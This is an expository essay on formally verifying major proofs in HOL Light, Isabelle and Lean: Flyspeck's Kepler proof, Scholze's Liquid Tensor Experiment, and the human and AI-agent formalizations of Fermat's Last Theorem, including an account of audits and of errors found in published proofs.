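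The most serious error was in the *main estimate*, the hardest part of the written proof. Looking outward from the central ball, we can divide the view into regions by drawing arcs between neighbors that are close together. The estimate requires each region to be bounded by a single polygon, but a region may contain an island, such as three balls joined only to one another. The original proof slid the island across the region until it came close enough to another ball to form a new arc, and repeated this until only simple polygons were left. Sliding the island does not change the quantities being estimated.

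While preparing the blueprint, the team noticed that the original argument had not ruled out an island getting stuck. As far as that argument showed, one of the island's balls could bump into a ball hidden behind an existing arc before any new arc had formed. A repair of about a dozen pages, published in a journal in 2010, shows that this never happens, so the original claim was correct. The repair assumes that two balls touch across one or more arcs and derives a contradiction for each possible arrangement. For instance, if two arcs with separate endpoints ran between the touching balls, the corresponding line segments would have to come within 1.044 of each other, but the spacing of the balls keeps them farther apart.

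Mathematicians, not a proof assistant, found this gap when they had to write out an argument in enough detail to formalize it. The formalization of the text had barely begun. Some of the benefit of formalization therefore comes from the preparation, and a careful rewriting without a computer might have found the same gap. But it is unclear who would have done that rewriting without a formal proof to aim for, since the referees had given up and the paper was already in print.

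The other notable error was in the Java program that lists the tame graphs. Hales and colleagues say that the referees had only glanced at its more than 2,000 lines. Bauer and Nipkow first confirmed that the original list of 5,128 graphs was complete, though 2,771 would have been enough because the rest were duplicates or unnecessary. But the formalization also exposed a bug in a shortcut that exploits symmetry. The faulty code never ran in the original proof, so the output was right. The bug did affect an early draft of the blueprint, which used a changed definition of "tame" and missed two graphs.

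Those were two possible counterexamples that the draft would never have ruled out. Testing the original output could not have revealed the bug, because that output contained no mistake. The bug mattered only when the team reused the program for a slightly different task, and people often reuse code because it worked before.

### Joining the pieces

Flyspeck never produced the whole theorem in one run. HOL Light's final theorem is

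```
|- the_nonlinear_inequalities /\ import_tame_classification
   ==> the_kepler_conjecture
```

where `/\` means "and" and `==>` means "implies". The written part and the linear programs are inside this theorem, and the other two parts appear as assumptions. In Flyspeck's *AnnouncingCompletion*, the team presented the result in exactly this form and explained where the proofs of the two assumptions came from.

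About 600 HOL Light sessions, running in parallel, proved the inequalities. HOL Light doesn't let a theorem pass from one session to another without its proof, because theorems with identical wording could mean different things if, for example, one session defined a constant as 2.52 and another defined it as 2.51. To get around this, the software wrote out each proved inequality with every definition, type and axiom behind it, down to the kernel, and saved a short digital fingerprint of that text. The team then built a special version of HOL Light that accepts a theorem without its proof if it finds the matching fingerprint. They used this version only to combine more than 23,000 pieces into the full list of inequalities, which also confirmed that no piece was missing.

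This protects well against sessions with conflicting definitions. It seems weaker against fraud, since someone who saved a fingerprint for an unproved inequality could presumably get it accepted. Hales and colleagues say an auditor should examine the design of the special version.

The tame graphs are more troublesome because their proof is in Isabelle, and HOL Light cannot easily import it. To save time, Isabelle turns its definitions into an ordinary program, runs the program and accepts the result as a theorem. HOL Light's kernel does not permit this. Hales therefore translated the theorem's statement, and all the definitions it relies on, into HOL Light by hand, and the HOL Light proof assumes the translated statement. He calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

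Suppose a translation error had made HOL Light's definition of "tame" too broad, so that it included a graph that Isabelle's definition excludes. The HOL Light proof would then assume that this graph is in the archive, which the Isabelle proof did not establish and which might be false. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the final theorem would no longer be evidence for the Kepler conjecture. A definition that was too narrow would be harmless, because the HOL Light proof shows that every counterexample yields a graph that is tame by HOL Light's definition.

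In their 2015 preprint, Hales and colleagues give reasons not to worry too much about the translation. They stress that it is a rote task requiring no mathematical reasoning, and that both systems generated the long list of graphs from the same file. They also argue that the theorem must hold in both systems if it holds in one. A tame graph has at most fifteen nodes, so the theorem is in principle a huge but finite statement built from "and", "or" and "not", which both systems treat the same way. This argument shows that a theorem proved in one system can safely be used in the other, but it doesn't show that the person who translated the statement copied it correctly.

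In 2018 three people worked on removing the weak link. Freek Wiedijk automatically translated the Isabelle definitions into OCaml, the programming language HOL Light is written in. John Harrison turned the result into HOL Light definitions, partly by hand, and Alexey Solovyev's experiments suggested that HOL Light could check the whole classification in about 3,000 hours. The work remained unpublished, and when Hales described it in 2022, somebody still needed to check whether Harrison's definitions agreed with Hales's.

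### Adams's audit

Adams, one of Flyspeck's managers, argues that a formal proof needs an audit before others rely on it. The auditor reruns the project's files, records the elementary inferences that the proof assistant makes, and replays those inferences in a second system that deserves more trust. Everything else the auditor has to inspect is then in the second system. Each step answers a different doubt:

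| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Rerun the original files | The files do not produce the claimed theorem, perhaps because of a late change |
| Replay the inferences in a second system | A bug in the first system, or a trick in the files, let a false theorem through |
| List the axioms | Somebody added an axiom that contradicts the others |
| Read the final statement and all the definitions behind it | The proof is correct but proves the wrong theorem |
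| Check how the system displays formulas | The statement on the screen differs from the one that the system proved |
| Bring all sessions into one | The parts rely on conflicting definitions or a bad translation |

Adams shows that HOL Light can display a theorem misleadingly. A user can name a variable "!y. y", and HOL Light then prints a trivial theorem as if it meant that some number is equal to every number.

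Adams wants the auditor to assume malicious intent throughout and not to rely on arguments that an innocent error is improbable. This standard is much stricter than the one experts usually use to defend HOL Light. Hales and colleagues write that HOL Light is extremely unlikely to create a false theorem unless a user hacks it on purpose. Adams replies, in effect, that a contributor might do so for pay or recognition, or a manager might do so to finish on time. He thinks the risk is greater when a project outsources its work, as Flyspeck did with its bounties.

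A user could also exploit a weakness in HOL Light to fake a proof. HOL Light proofs are written in OCaml, which at the time let a program alter a piece of text after creating it. Adams gives five lines of code that change the name of the constant "true" from T to F, obtain a proof of "false", and then change the name back. Afterwards the system shows no sign of the change.

Early in his paper, Adams reproduces a typical piece of a Flyspeck proof, and several pages later he admits that he doctored it. He changed an exponent in a spherical trigonometry formula from 2 to 4, which makes the lemma false. HOL Light still accepts it because Adams used `eval`, a function from the project's own files that returns a piece of data without checking its type. He gave it data that looks the same in the computer's memory as a theorem would, and HOL Light treated it as one. The name `eval` occurs more than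 30 other times in the project's hundreds of thousands of lines, always harmlessly, so an auditor who read every line could easily miss the fraud. The replay would expose it, because there are no inferences to record for the forged theorem.

People still have to read the definitions, but a HOL Light theorem in an appendix to the 2015 preprint can help them. It collects familiar facts about the concepts in the statement, including that the square of √x is x when x isn't negative, that π/4 is within a given distance of the partial sums of 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …, and that distance in space follows the usual formula. A badly wrong definition of π or distance would have made this theorem impossible to prove.

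Adams did part of the audit himself. He replayed the written part of the proof, about 1.3 billion elementary inferences, in HOL Zero, a small system designed for this purpose, and again in a basic copy of HOL Light. Both replays produced the same final theorem as the project, with no added axioms in either system. He read the statement and the definition of a packing and found that they had the intended meaning, but he did not review all the other definitions.

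The audit did not cover the tame graphs, the linear programs or the inequalities, which are all assumptions in the version of the theorem that Adams replayed. Hales and colleagues write that the replay in HOL Zero "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof", but this can only apply to the written part. The audit also left out the connections between the parts, including the hand translation. Adams says that his audit isn't independent because he was involved in Flyspeck.

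Hales reports that the Flyspeck team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee each reran all the parts, including the long calculations. Reruns are good evidence that the files work and that no hardware fault spoiled the result. They would not reveal a mistranslated definition or a forged lemma, because the same files would produce the same result each time.

Adams thinks a full audit is feasible but difficult. Somebody would have to rework the Isabelle part so that another system could replay it, then load the 600 sessions into one, which he estimates could take a month of computing. If that proves impossible, people will have to review the joins by hand.

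Even replaying a proof in a second system is not a fully independent check if the two systems share components. HOL Zero, like HOL Light, is written in OCaml, although it makes its own copies of text to guard against alteration. Timothy Chow (2025) raised the same issue for Lean in *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, a forum discussion named after an earlier paper by Adams. He asked how to export a Lean proof and check it with separate software, and suspected that an auditor would be tempted to reuse the original proof's version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers. A bug in that library could then affect both checks.

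## The Liquid Tensor Experiment: checking a proof its author doubted

Hales turned to a formal proof after referees had spent years on his work. Peter Scholze, a number theorist in Bonn who won a Fields Medal in 2018, wanted one partly because he had doubts about refereeing. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) reports that he suggested referees might not look deeply into one part of his work with Dustin Clausen of the University of Copenhagen. On 5 December 2020 he published a challenge on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean. He asked for a formalization of a theorem that he and Clausen, after "a lot of struggles", believed they had proved. The project became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment, after the rock band Liquid Tension Experiment.

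### The theorem

Topological spaces are the standard way to record which points of a set lie close together. Scholze and Clausen want to replace them with *condensed sets* because topological spaces combine badly with algebra. For example, the real numbers can have their usual notion of closeness, or one in which every number is isolated from the others. Sending each number in the isolated version to the same number in the usual version pairs the two sets one to one. In ordinary algebra, such a map shows that two groups have the same structure, and many standard tools depend on this. Here the two versions still differ, so the tools fail. In the condensed theory, an extra object records the difference, and the tools work again.

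The building blocks of condensed sets are *profinite sets*, which resemble clouds of separate points. The set of all infinite decimal expansions is one example. Gluing together expansions that have the same value, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…, turns it into the interval from 0 to 1. This approach suits the p-adic numbers that number theorists use, but it was much less clear that it could handle analysis over the real numbers. That depends on the theorem that Scholze stated in *Liquid tensor experiment*, his challenge. For real numbers 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, it says that

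Extⁱ(Mₚ′(S), V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

Here S is any profinite set, and Mₚ′(S) is a space of measures on S, which are ways of spreading positive and negative weight over it. V is a *p-Banach space*, a complete vector space in which multiplying a vector by a number a multiplies its length by |a|ᵖ instead of |a|. Scholze and Clausen first hoped to use only the usual spaces, where p = 1. But a known construction combines two such spaces into a larger one that falls outside the class, so they had to allow smaller values of p.

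Ext describes such combinations. The elements of Ext¹(A, B) are the ways to build a larger object out of B and A. For example, two copies of the group with two elements can be combined as pairs of bits or as a clock with four hours, so Ext¹ has two elements in that case. If Ext¹ is zero, A and B can only be put side by side. The higher Ext groups measure similar but subtler obstructions. The theorem therefore rules out unexpected combinations of the measures with V. It follows that a large class of real vector spaces, the *liquid* ones, is closed under the usual algebraic constructions. Johan Commelin of the University of Freiburg, who led the formalization, told Nature that the theorem is what allows the real numbers to enter the new framework.

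### Scholze's doubts

Scholze found the proof during one week in July 2019, working almost entirely in his head, according to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021). By Thursday only one piece was missing. He was hungover on Friday but finished the proof that day, because he doubted he could rebuild the argument in his head after a weekend away. He wrote it down that November.

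The estimates made the proof difficult. It has to control the sizes of many objects through a long series of algebraic constructions, which requires choosing constants in exactly the right order. Order matters because "for every number, there exists a larger number" is true, but "there exists a number larger than every number" is false. The central statement in Scholze's proof alternates "for every" and "there exists" six times. He wrote that it might be the most logically involved statement he had ever proved.

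Scholze wrote that "being 99.9% sure is not enough" for a theorem of such foundational importance. His challenge gives ten reasons for wanting a formal check, several of them about other readers. He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the world were working through condensed mathematics, but all those he knew of had stopped short of this proof. He expected people to use the theorem as a black box, so a mistake could go unnoticed. He also knew he could be persuasive when he was wrong. He had twice received full marks for a wrong solution in selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and some top mathematicians had approved his proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture before a fatal mistake turned up.

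Voevodsky described the same danger after it had affected his own work twice, whereas Scholze recognized it before many people had built on the theorem.

### Two milestones

Scholze identified Theorem 9.4 in his lecture notes as the main technical ingredient he was unsure about, so Commelin made it the first target. In *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, Commelin (2023) writes that just stating the theorem in Lean took him a month. He then opened the project to others, and about fifteen people contributed. Commelin and Patrick Massot edited and expanded Scholze's lecture notes into the *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, and Commelin posted separate pieces of the proof on the Lean community's discussion board. In May 2021, for example, the Cambridge graduate student Bhavik Mehta picked Gordan's lemma because it was close to his research, and formalized it in a week.

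The contributors followed the manuscript line by line. Lean displayed what remained to be proved, and they went back to the manuscript to see how to continue. Sometimes the manuscript did not make the next step clear either, so they asked Scholze, who usually resolved the question quickly, as *Accepted proofs* describes.

Commelin finished the formal proof of the first target, Theorem 9.4, on 29 May 2021, and Scholze announced the result on 5 June. Quanta Magazine reported that Lean had verified his work as "100% correct". This overstated what had been checked, because the team had not yet derived the main theorem from Theorem 9.4. But Scholze said that Theorem 9.4 was the only result he had been worried about and that he had no remaining doubts about the main proof.

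Getting from Theorem 9.4 to the main theorem took another year. On paper, this step uses a lot of standard algebra that an expert reader would take for granted, but much of it did not yet exist in Lean. The team had to define Ext generally enough and prove that the standard algebraic tools work for condensed groups. They completed the proof on 14 July 2022, during a workshop in the United States, according to the announcement Commelin drafted in the forum thread *blogpost* (2022).

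### Slips and simplifications

In June 2021, Scholze concluded that the proof in his notes was correct up to "some usual slight imprecisions". One of them had him "sweating a little bit" for a day. At one point, the proof measures the size of a family of elements by the smallest size among its members. Scholze had assumed that a smallest size exists, but an infinite family may not have one. For example, the numbers 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on get as close to 1 as we like without reaching it. The proof therefore has to use a member whose size is slightly above the limit. The later estimates had enough room for this excess, and the repair needed only minor changes.

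A second problem was in one of a lemma's hypotheses. Scholze quickly corrected that too, but he said both slips were the kind he had worried about. He said the proof "walks a fine line" and might have failed if the constants had turned out very different from those he had claimed.

The formalization also made the proof simpler. The original version used Breen–Deligne resolutions, which replace a group with a sequence of more manageable ones. Proving that these resolutions exist requires results from homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. The team listed the properties that the argument required and looked for something easier that had them. *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a progress report the Lean community wrote between the two milestones, explains that a construction by the mathematician MacLane was enough. To use it, the team needed a new lemma, which says that if all the Ext groups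 vanish for MacLane's construction, they also vanish for the original group. The team knew of no published proof of this lemma.

Scholze also learned why his proof works. The theorem is about real vector spaces, but the proof takes a detour through arithmetic, replacing real numbers with series that have whole-number coefficients, much like decimal expansions. In his challenge he wondered whether he had chosen this route out of a number theorist's prejudice and asked whether anyone could prove the theorem directly over the reals. The team then had to formalize a good deal of convex geometry for Gordan's lemma, which made Scholze realize that the detour turns a non-convex problem over the reals into a convex problem over the integers.

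A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. When p is less than 1, the regions used to measure size are not convex. For p = ½, one such region is the set of points (x, y) with √|x| + √|y| ≤ 1. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, because √½ + √½ is about 1.41, which is more than 1. For a series with whole-number coefficients, the proof instead adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, each multiplied by a fixed weight. That sum involves no roots of the coefficients, so the region no longer curves inward.

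These discoveries came from people working through the argument and talking about it. Commelin told Nature that anyone who just looks at the Lean code will have a very hard time understanding the proof. Scholze's confidence, too, came from the conversations. In comments quoted in *Accepted proofs*, he says he was completely sure he had made some slips, so he would have been extremely suspicious if he had only been told that everything was correct. He was convinced because he saw the team run into the nasty details he expected, along with some he had not expected. He added that the computer did not matter to him, and that a human checker known for insisting on the right details would have done as well.

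He was therefore relying on evidence about the informal text. Unlike the Flyspeck team, the Liquid Tensor team stayed close to the original manuscript in the first half of the project, so its work is good evidence that the written proof of Theorem 9.4 was sound apart from the slips the team found.

### Testing the definitions

Somebody who had not followed those conversations would start from the formal statement, which looks reassuringly like the original. For a profinite set S and a p-Banach space V, its conclusion is:

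```
∀ i > 0, Ext i (ℳ_{p'} S) V ≅ 0
```

Commelin and Topaz (2023) write in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* that the full statement depends on several thousand definitions, most of them from mathlib. If one of those definitions made Ext zero in every case, the theorem would be trivial. DeDeo (2023) reports in *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* that Commelin raised this possibility in a talk, saying the team could have done it out of malice or stupidity.

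The team had joked about the same thing after finishing, and then began to ask how anyone could rule it out. They responded by writing five short files, each proving facts that should hold if the definitions are right. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* explains these files for readers who know little Lean. The last column of the table below gives an example of a mistake each test would expose.

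| Object | Facts proved about it | A mistake this would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | They form an ordered field without gaps, and every other such field is a copy of them | Using the rational numbers instead |
| Profinite sets | They have the three textbook properties, and every space with those properties counts as one | A definition that is too broad or too narrow |
| Measures | They match a separate description in terms of continuous functions | An error in the construction used in the theorem |
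| p-Banach spaces | Lengths scale as they should, and a standard space of sequences is an example | A definition that nothing satisfies |
| Ext | Ext⁰(A, B) is the group of maps from A to B, and Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is a copy of ℤ/n | Defining Ext as zero |

In the last row, ℤ/n is the group of hours on a clock with n hours. For n = 2 the result is a group with two elements, as in the example of the bits and the clock, so Ext is not always zero. This test uses ordinary groups, but the theorem is about condensed ones, so the team also proved that its Ext has a universal property, which determines Ext completely and covers the condensed case. Stating that property requires another definition that was missing from mathlib, so the team wrote that too, and a skeptic would have to read it.

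Commelin and Topaz compare the method to the saying that if something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is a duck. A definition can pass every test and still be wrong in a case nobody tried. A dishonest team could also pick only tests that its faulty definition would pass. The Lean community invites readers to write their own tests.

The difficulty of the proof is some further evidence. If Ext had been zero by accident, the theorem would have followed in a few lines without Theorem 9.4, and somebody would probably have noticed. Commelin and Topaz point out that such accidents are rare because honest mathematicians are guided by their understanding of the objects when they write a formal proof. Machine-written proofs may lack this safeguard.

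Commelin and Topaz think it is a great advantage to have to judge only the definitions, because that leaves much less to take on trust. Scholze disagrees. In remarks made after the project ended, which Commelin quotes, he called it "unfeasible" to check the definitions and said it is easier to become convinced that a proof contains enough ideas than to become absolutely certain of every definition in the statement. He is probably right about experts who already know the argument, but few people are in that position, and everyone else can assess five readable files much more easily than a proof that the study groups had avoided.

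### A proof too big for one mind

Commelin (2022), in *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, argues that formalization also changes who can check a proof. A reader of a long informal proof has to remember definitions, side conditions and earlier results at once. Scholze said he could not keep all the objects in his "RAM" while looking for the proof, and he thought readers would have the same problem. A contributor working in Lean needs only the lemma at hand and the statements it uses, so a group can check a proof even if no member has the whole argument in mind.

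The team used `sorry` to divide the work. For instance, someone could state without proof that condensed groups form an *abelian category*, which roughly means that the standard algebraic tools apply to them. Everybody could then use those tools while someone else proved the statement. Partway through, the team had to extend its definition of Ext from single objects to sequences of objects. Lean marked every proof that the change broke, and proofs that relied only on the general properties of Ext still worked. The referees of Wiles's manuscript had also divided the work, but had no mechanical way to confirm that they all understood a shared definition the same way.

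Commelin's experience partly supports his claim. He says his attempts to understand the proof on paper "all failed dramatically", yet he led its formalization. But his understanding grew along the way. When asked in June 2021 who understood the proof besides its authors, Scholze guessed that the computer and Commelin did. Scholze was also available for questions throughout. So most contributors could do without an overview, and the leader could start without one, but the project did not test whether a team can succeed without access to anyone who has ever understood the whole argument.

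### "We already knew this"

Commelin nearly didn't take the project on. He told Quanta Magazine that he could imagine spending two years on it, announcing that the proof was fine, and hearing, "Wow, we already knew this, Peter proved it." He asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the importance of the work, and Scholze responded with the blog post.

The imagined critics would have been right that the theorem was true. The formalization overturned nothing, and Scholze described his doubts as small. But the critics' confidence would have come from Scholze's reputation, and he knew better than anyone how little the proof had been checked. He later said that the first half of the project had "radically changed" his confidence in the argument. Commelin and Topaz mention that the theory had already led to new algebraic proofs of classical results in geometry, so an error in its foundations would have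 affected other work too.

The objection has more force against the second half, which Scholze said added nothing to his confidence because it was already at 100%. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) makes the related point that verification is most compelling when a theorem's correctness is in doubt. By that standard, the first six months were more valuable than the year that followed, although only the completed project gave outsiders a formal proof of the theorem Scholze had asked about.

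A careful human reader might have achieved as much as the first half of the project did. Scholze called the experience "very similar to going through this with a very careful colleague". But he had written the proof down a year before his challenge, and as far as he knew, no colleague had gone through it by then. About fifteen people joined in when the task was to formalize it.

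## Fermat's Last Theorem: the human project and the machine proof of 2026

Scholze wanted a formal proof because hardly anyone had read his argument closely. Buzzard, who had published Scholze's challenge on his blog, chose a much more closely studied proof for his own project, that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, the slides for an April 2026 talk, Buzzard (2026) writes, "Everyone knows the proof is fine." Number theorists have taught and extended it ever since Wiles and Taylor closed the gap found in 1993.

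He had other reasons for formalizing it. He wanted to test what systems like Lean can do, and to add parts of the Langlands program, a large body of partly unproved ideas connecting number theory with other fields, to Lean. He also wanted a version of the proof that readers could explore interactively, and part of him just wanted to check that the proof was correct.

### Reducing the theorem to the 1980s

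Buzzard, a former student of Taylor, had been talking about the idea since 2017. He presented the project in April 2024 in a seminar talk, *On the ingredients for Fermat*, and that October he began work on a five-year grant from the EPSRC, a British research council.

Written out in full, the proof runs to between 2,000 and 3,000 pages. When Buzzard applied for the grant in 2023, a typical formalization covered a few hundred pages at most, so he promised only to formalize a proof that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from a precise list of theorems known in the 1980s. He compares this to formalizing the papers by Wiles and by Taylor and Wiles, which total about 150 pages, but not their references. Like Flyspeck's final theorem, the result would rest on assumptions. The Flyspeck team had proved its assumptions formally, but Buzzard's readers would have to trust the older literature.

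The original proof starts by supposing that there is a solution. It is enough to rule out n = 4, which Fermat did himself, and odd prime exponents p, because every larger n is a multiple of one of these. A solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ would give an elliptic curve, the *Frey curve*:

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

Points on such a curve can be added together. The points for which p copies add up to zero form a finite set, and the symmetries of the algebraic numbers permute that set. Number theorists call this action the curve's mod p representation. A theorem by Barry Mazur implies that the representation is irreducible, meaning it has no smaller representation inside it. Wiles and Taylor showed that the curve is *modular*, meaning that its arithmetic matches that of a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then implies that the same representation must come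 from a much simpler modular form, one of weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists, so the supposed solution cannot exist.

Most of the work goes into showing that the curve is modular. Wiles began with the mod 3 representation, for which the Langlands–Tunnell theorem gives a modular form. He then used a *modularity lifting theorem* to deduce that the curve itself is modular. When the argument did not work with 3, he used 5 instead.

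Buzzard is formalizing a later proof, based on ideas of Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the AI company's account of its own formalization, says that Taylor planned most of this route. The route avoids the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and Ribet's theorem but needs a more general modularity lifting theorem. For now, Buzzard's formalization assumes Mazur's theorem and some other results from that period.

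Buzzard and several collaborators spent most of 2025 defining a space of automorphic forms, which generalize modular forms, and proving that it is finite-dimensional. The finiteness result was known in the 1960s, so the plan allowed him to assume it, but he wanted the central objects of the proof in mathlib. By April 2026 he had lectured through the informal argument and reduced Fermat's Last Theorem to statements from the 1980s plus one modularity lifting theorem. He or his student Andrew Yang would next start formalizing the proof of the lifting theorem. Buzzard was confident of finishing the reduction by 2029, but could not see a path to formalizing everything by then.

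Buzzard had also begun to try AI tools. For a workshop in London in July 2026, he had two AI systems use classic papers to write an exposition of one of the theories he needed, and he gave it to the company Logos Research to formalize. On the first day, Logos reported an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. Buzzard checked and found that the AI-written exposition was wrong.

### The fault in divided powers

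The project had already encountered an error in the human literature in late 2024. The error concerned crystalline cohomology, one of the tools behind Wiles's proof, which attaches algebraic invariants to equations considered modulo a prime. Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalizing in Lean the theory of *divided powers*, which crystalline cohomology depends on.

Many useful formulas contain the expression xⁿ/n!. In arithmetic modulo p, this expression is undefined once n reaches p, because n! is then a multiple of p and counts as zero. A divided power structure supplies functions γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on that satisfy the same rules as xⁿ/n! without division. For example, γ₁(x) = x, and γₘ(x) times γₙ(x) is γₘ₊ₙ(x) multiplied by the binomial coefficient C(m+n, m). *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025) covers the basic theory, which nobody had formalized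 before in any proof assistant.

In 1965 Norbert Roby constructed the most general example, the *universal divided power algebra* Γ_R(M). Here R is a ring and M is a module, which is like a vector space with coefficients in R. In the simplest case, the elements are finite sums of symbols T⁽ⁿ⁾ that stand for Tⁿ/n!. To find what γ₂ should do to T⁽²⁾, we square T²/2 and divide by 2. This gives T⁴/8, which is 3T⁽⁴⁾ because 4! is 24. The result has no fractions, so it also makes sense in rings where division is impossible.

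It is hard to show that this always works. The rules leave only one possible value for γₙ of an element written in a particular way, but most elements can be written in many ways, and the values might disagree. Roby's proof that they agree contains the mistake, as Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025) explain in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*. He had shown in an earlier paper what happens when the coefficients are extended from R to a larger system S:

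S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M).

The symbol S ⊗ means "extend the coefficients to S", and on the right it applies to M as well. In the proof of Lemma 8 of the 1965 paper, Roby quoted this result as

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(M),

and used it to carry divided powers over from Γ_R(M) to Γ_S(M).

Without the missing S ⊗, the two sides can be different algebras. For example, when R is the real numbers and S and M are both the complex numbers, M has two dimensions over R, so the left side is the algebra of complex polynomials in two variables. But M has only one dimension over S, so Γ_S(M) is the algebra of complex polynomials in one variable.

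A human reader who remembers the theorem can easily overlook the missing symbol. In Lean the two algebras are different objects, and a theorem about one does not apply to the other without a further proof. Buzzard recounted that Lean did not accept the published argument, which turned out on closer inspection to be flawed. The flaw was discovered by accident, according to a summary of New Scientist's report that Wheeler (2024) posted to a mailing list.

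Experts expected the proof to be repaired. In December 2024 Buzzard wrote on his blog that mathematicians had used crystalline cohomology so heavily since the 1970s that a real problem with it would have come to light. This defence of accepted theorems by long use was right about the theorem, but use had not exposed the faulty proof, which had stood for almost sixty years. A sounder argument was already in print, but only as a sketch, in an appendix to a book by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández estimate that the appendix condenses more than 100 pages of argument into 15.

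Their repair in Lean follows the same idea as the sketch, which was also Roby's main idea. They first replace R by a ring of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, and M by a module with a basis. There they temporarily allow fractions so that they can define γₙ(x) as xⁿ/n!, and then show that the fractions cancel, as they did for 3T⁽⁴⁾. Returning to R and M makes some different elements equal, so they finally check that the divided powers of those elements also become equal.

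In December 2025 this argument took about 900 lines of Lean and still relied on one unformalized proposition of Roby's, entered as an axiom. Experts had been satisfied with the published alternative long before that. Formalizers could not stop there, because Lean cannot accept a proof on the grounds that it is surely fixable. In the abstract of a May 2025 talk, *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard listed the holes found in old mathematics among the project's unexpected consequences.

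### Why Buzzard doubted the machines

In his April 2026 slides, Buzzard described companies that had formalized a textbook or a prize-winning proof within a week. He acknowledged that someone could therefore suggest he spend the grant money on a cruise and let the tools of 2028 finish the work. When an employee of one of these companies, Math Inc, posted about formalizing all of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard laughed, and he said in the slides that he was still laughing but might stop later.

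Buzzard thought the companies had chosen their targets carefully. In every case, the definitions were already in mathlib or took a few lines to write. A full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs objects that mathlib lacked and that are difficult to define well. As a test, he had asked an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms. Its first attempt was wrong, its second less wrong and its third nearly right, but by then he thought it would have been easier to write the definition himself.

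He set two challenges for anyone who believed that AI would soon formalize the whole theorem. One was to formalize Mazur's theorem, whose proof is a 150-page paper from 1977. The other was to formalize just the definition of certain spaces that classify higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. He said every known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs both.

### The theorem graph

Four months later, a small team at Anthropic set its AI model Claude to work on the whole theorem. Many copies of the model, called agents, worked in parallel. The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some progress early on but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, comes from those attempts.

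The effort succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from the group of Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also works at Columbia University. The Liquid Tensor team had divided its work roughly by having people fill in each `sorry` in a shared set of files. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* why this approach is not enough for agents. A change to one file can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, and agents that edit the same files get in each other's way.

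Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs apart. Each theorem has its own page with a formal statement that nobody can change once it is posted. A proof may use any other theorem on the platform, including ones that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call such a proof a *proof-sketch*. Their example is the sensitivity conjecture, a statement about networks shaped like high-dimensional cubes. Hao Huang proved it in 2019. The proof-sketch derives the conjecture from three main lemmas and a small auxiliary fact. Each becomes a separate task that an agent can attempt without downloading or compiling the main proof. Once agents have proved them all, the platform automatically marks the conjecture as proved.

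We can draw this as a graph, with an arrow from each theorem to the theorems its proof uses. Claude's agents consulted the graph to decide what to prove next, so none of them had to remember the state of the whole project. They could also search plain-language descriptions of the statements and reuse what others had done.

Agents can also submit disproofs. In the sensitivity project, one agent based a proof sketch on a lemma that was false in a boundary case. Another agent disproved the lemma, and the first replaced it with a version that included the missing condition. A false lemma cannot be part of a finished proof because Lean will not accept a proof of it, but every theorem that relies on the lemma stays unproved until someone finds a way to prove it without the lemma.

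### Eleven days in August

The successful run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026. Claude followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of the original argument, not the modern proof that Buzzard is working on. According to Anthropic's account, the only Lean or mathematics the human team wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. People did comment on priorities, for instance asking the agents to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

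Claude also built on a good deal of human work. Besides mathlib, it used the Imperial project's blueprint for the opening reduction and adapted 106 files from that project and from an earlier formalization by Alex Best and others. The earlier formalization proves Fermat's Last Theorem for exponents that are *regular* primes, which meet a technical condition under which a much older argument works. Claude's main argument covers only primes from 17 upwards, but the smallest irregular prime is 37, so the earlier formalization covers the exponents that Claude's argument leaves out.

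The agents were much faster than their own estimates. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished the case they needed at about 9:40 that evening. On the tenth day, one agent took a little over two hours to finish a step that another had expected to take weeks. At 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, the agents proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked Ribet's theorem, modularity lifting and Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

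Before starting on a statement, the agents usually had other agents check whether it was true. On the last morning, an agent approved a false lemma after arguing for one case in general terms, and another agent found the counterexample by computing that case. That evening, an agent discovered that it had approved another false claim by cancelling a multiplication in a setting where different things can have the same multiple. On a clock, for example, doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6 o'clock, although 3 and 9 are different. These reviewers had many of the weaknesses of human referees, but they were there to save the agents wasted effort, and the soundness of the proof did not depend on them.

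### Checking the result

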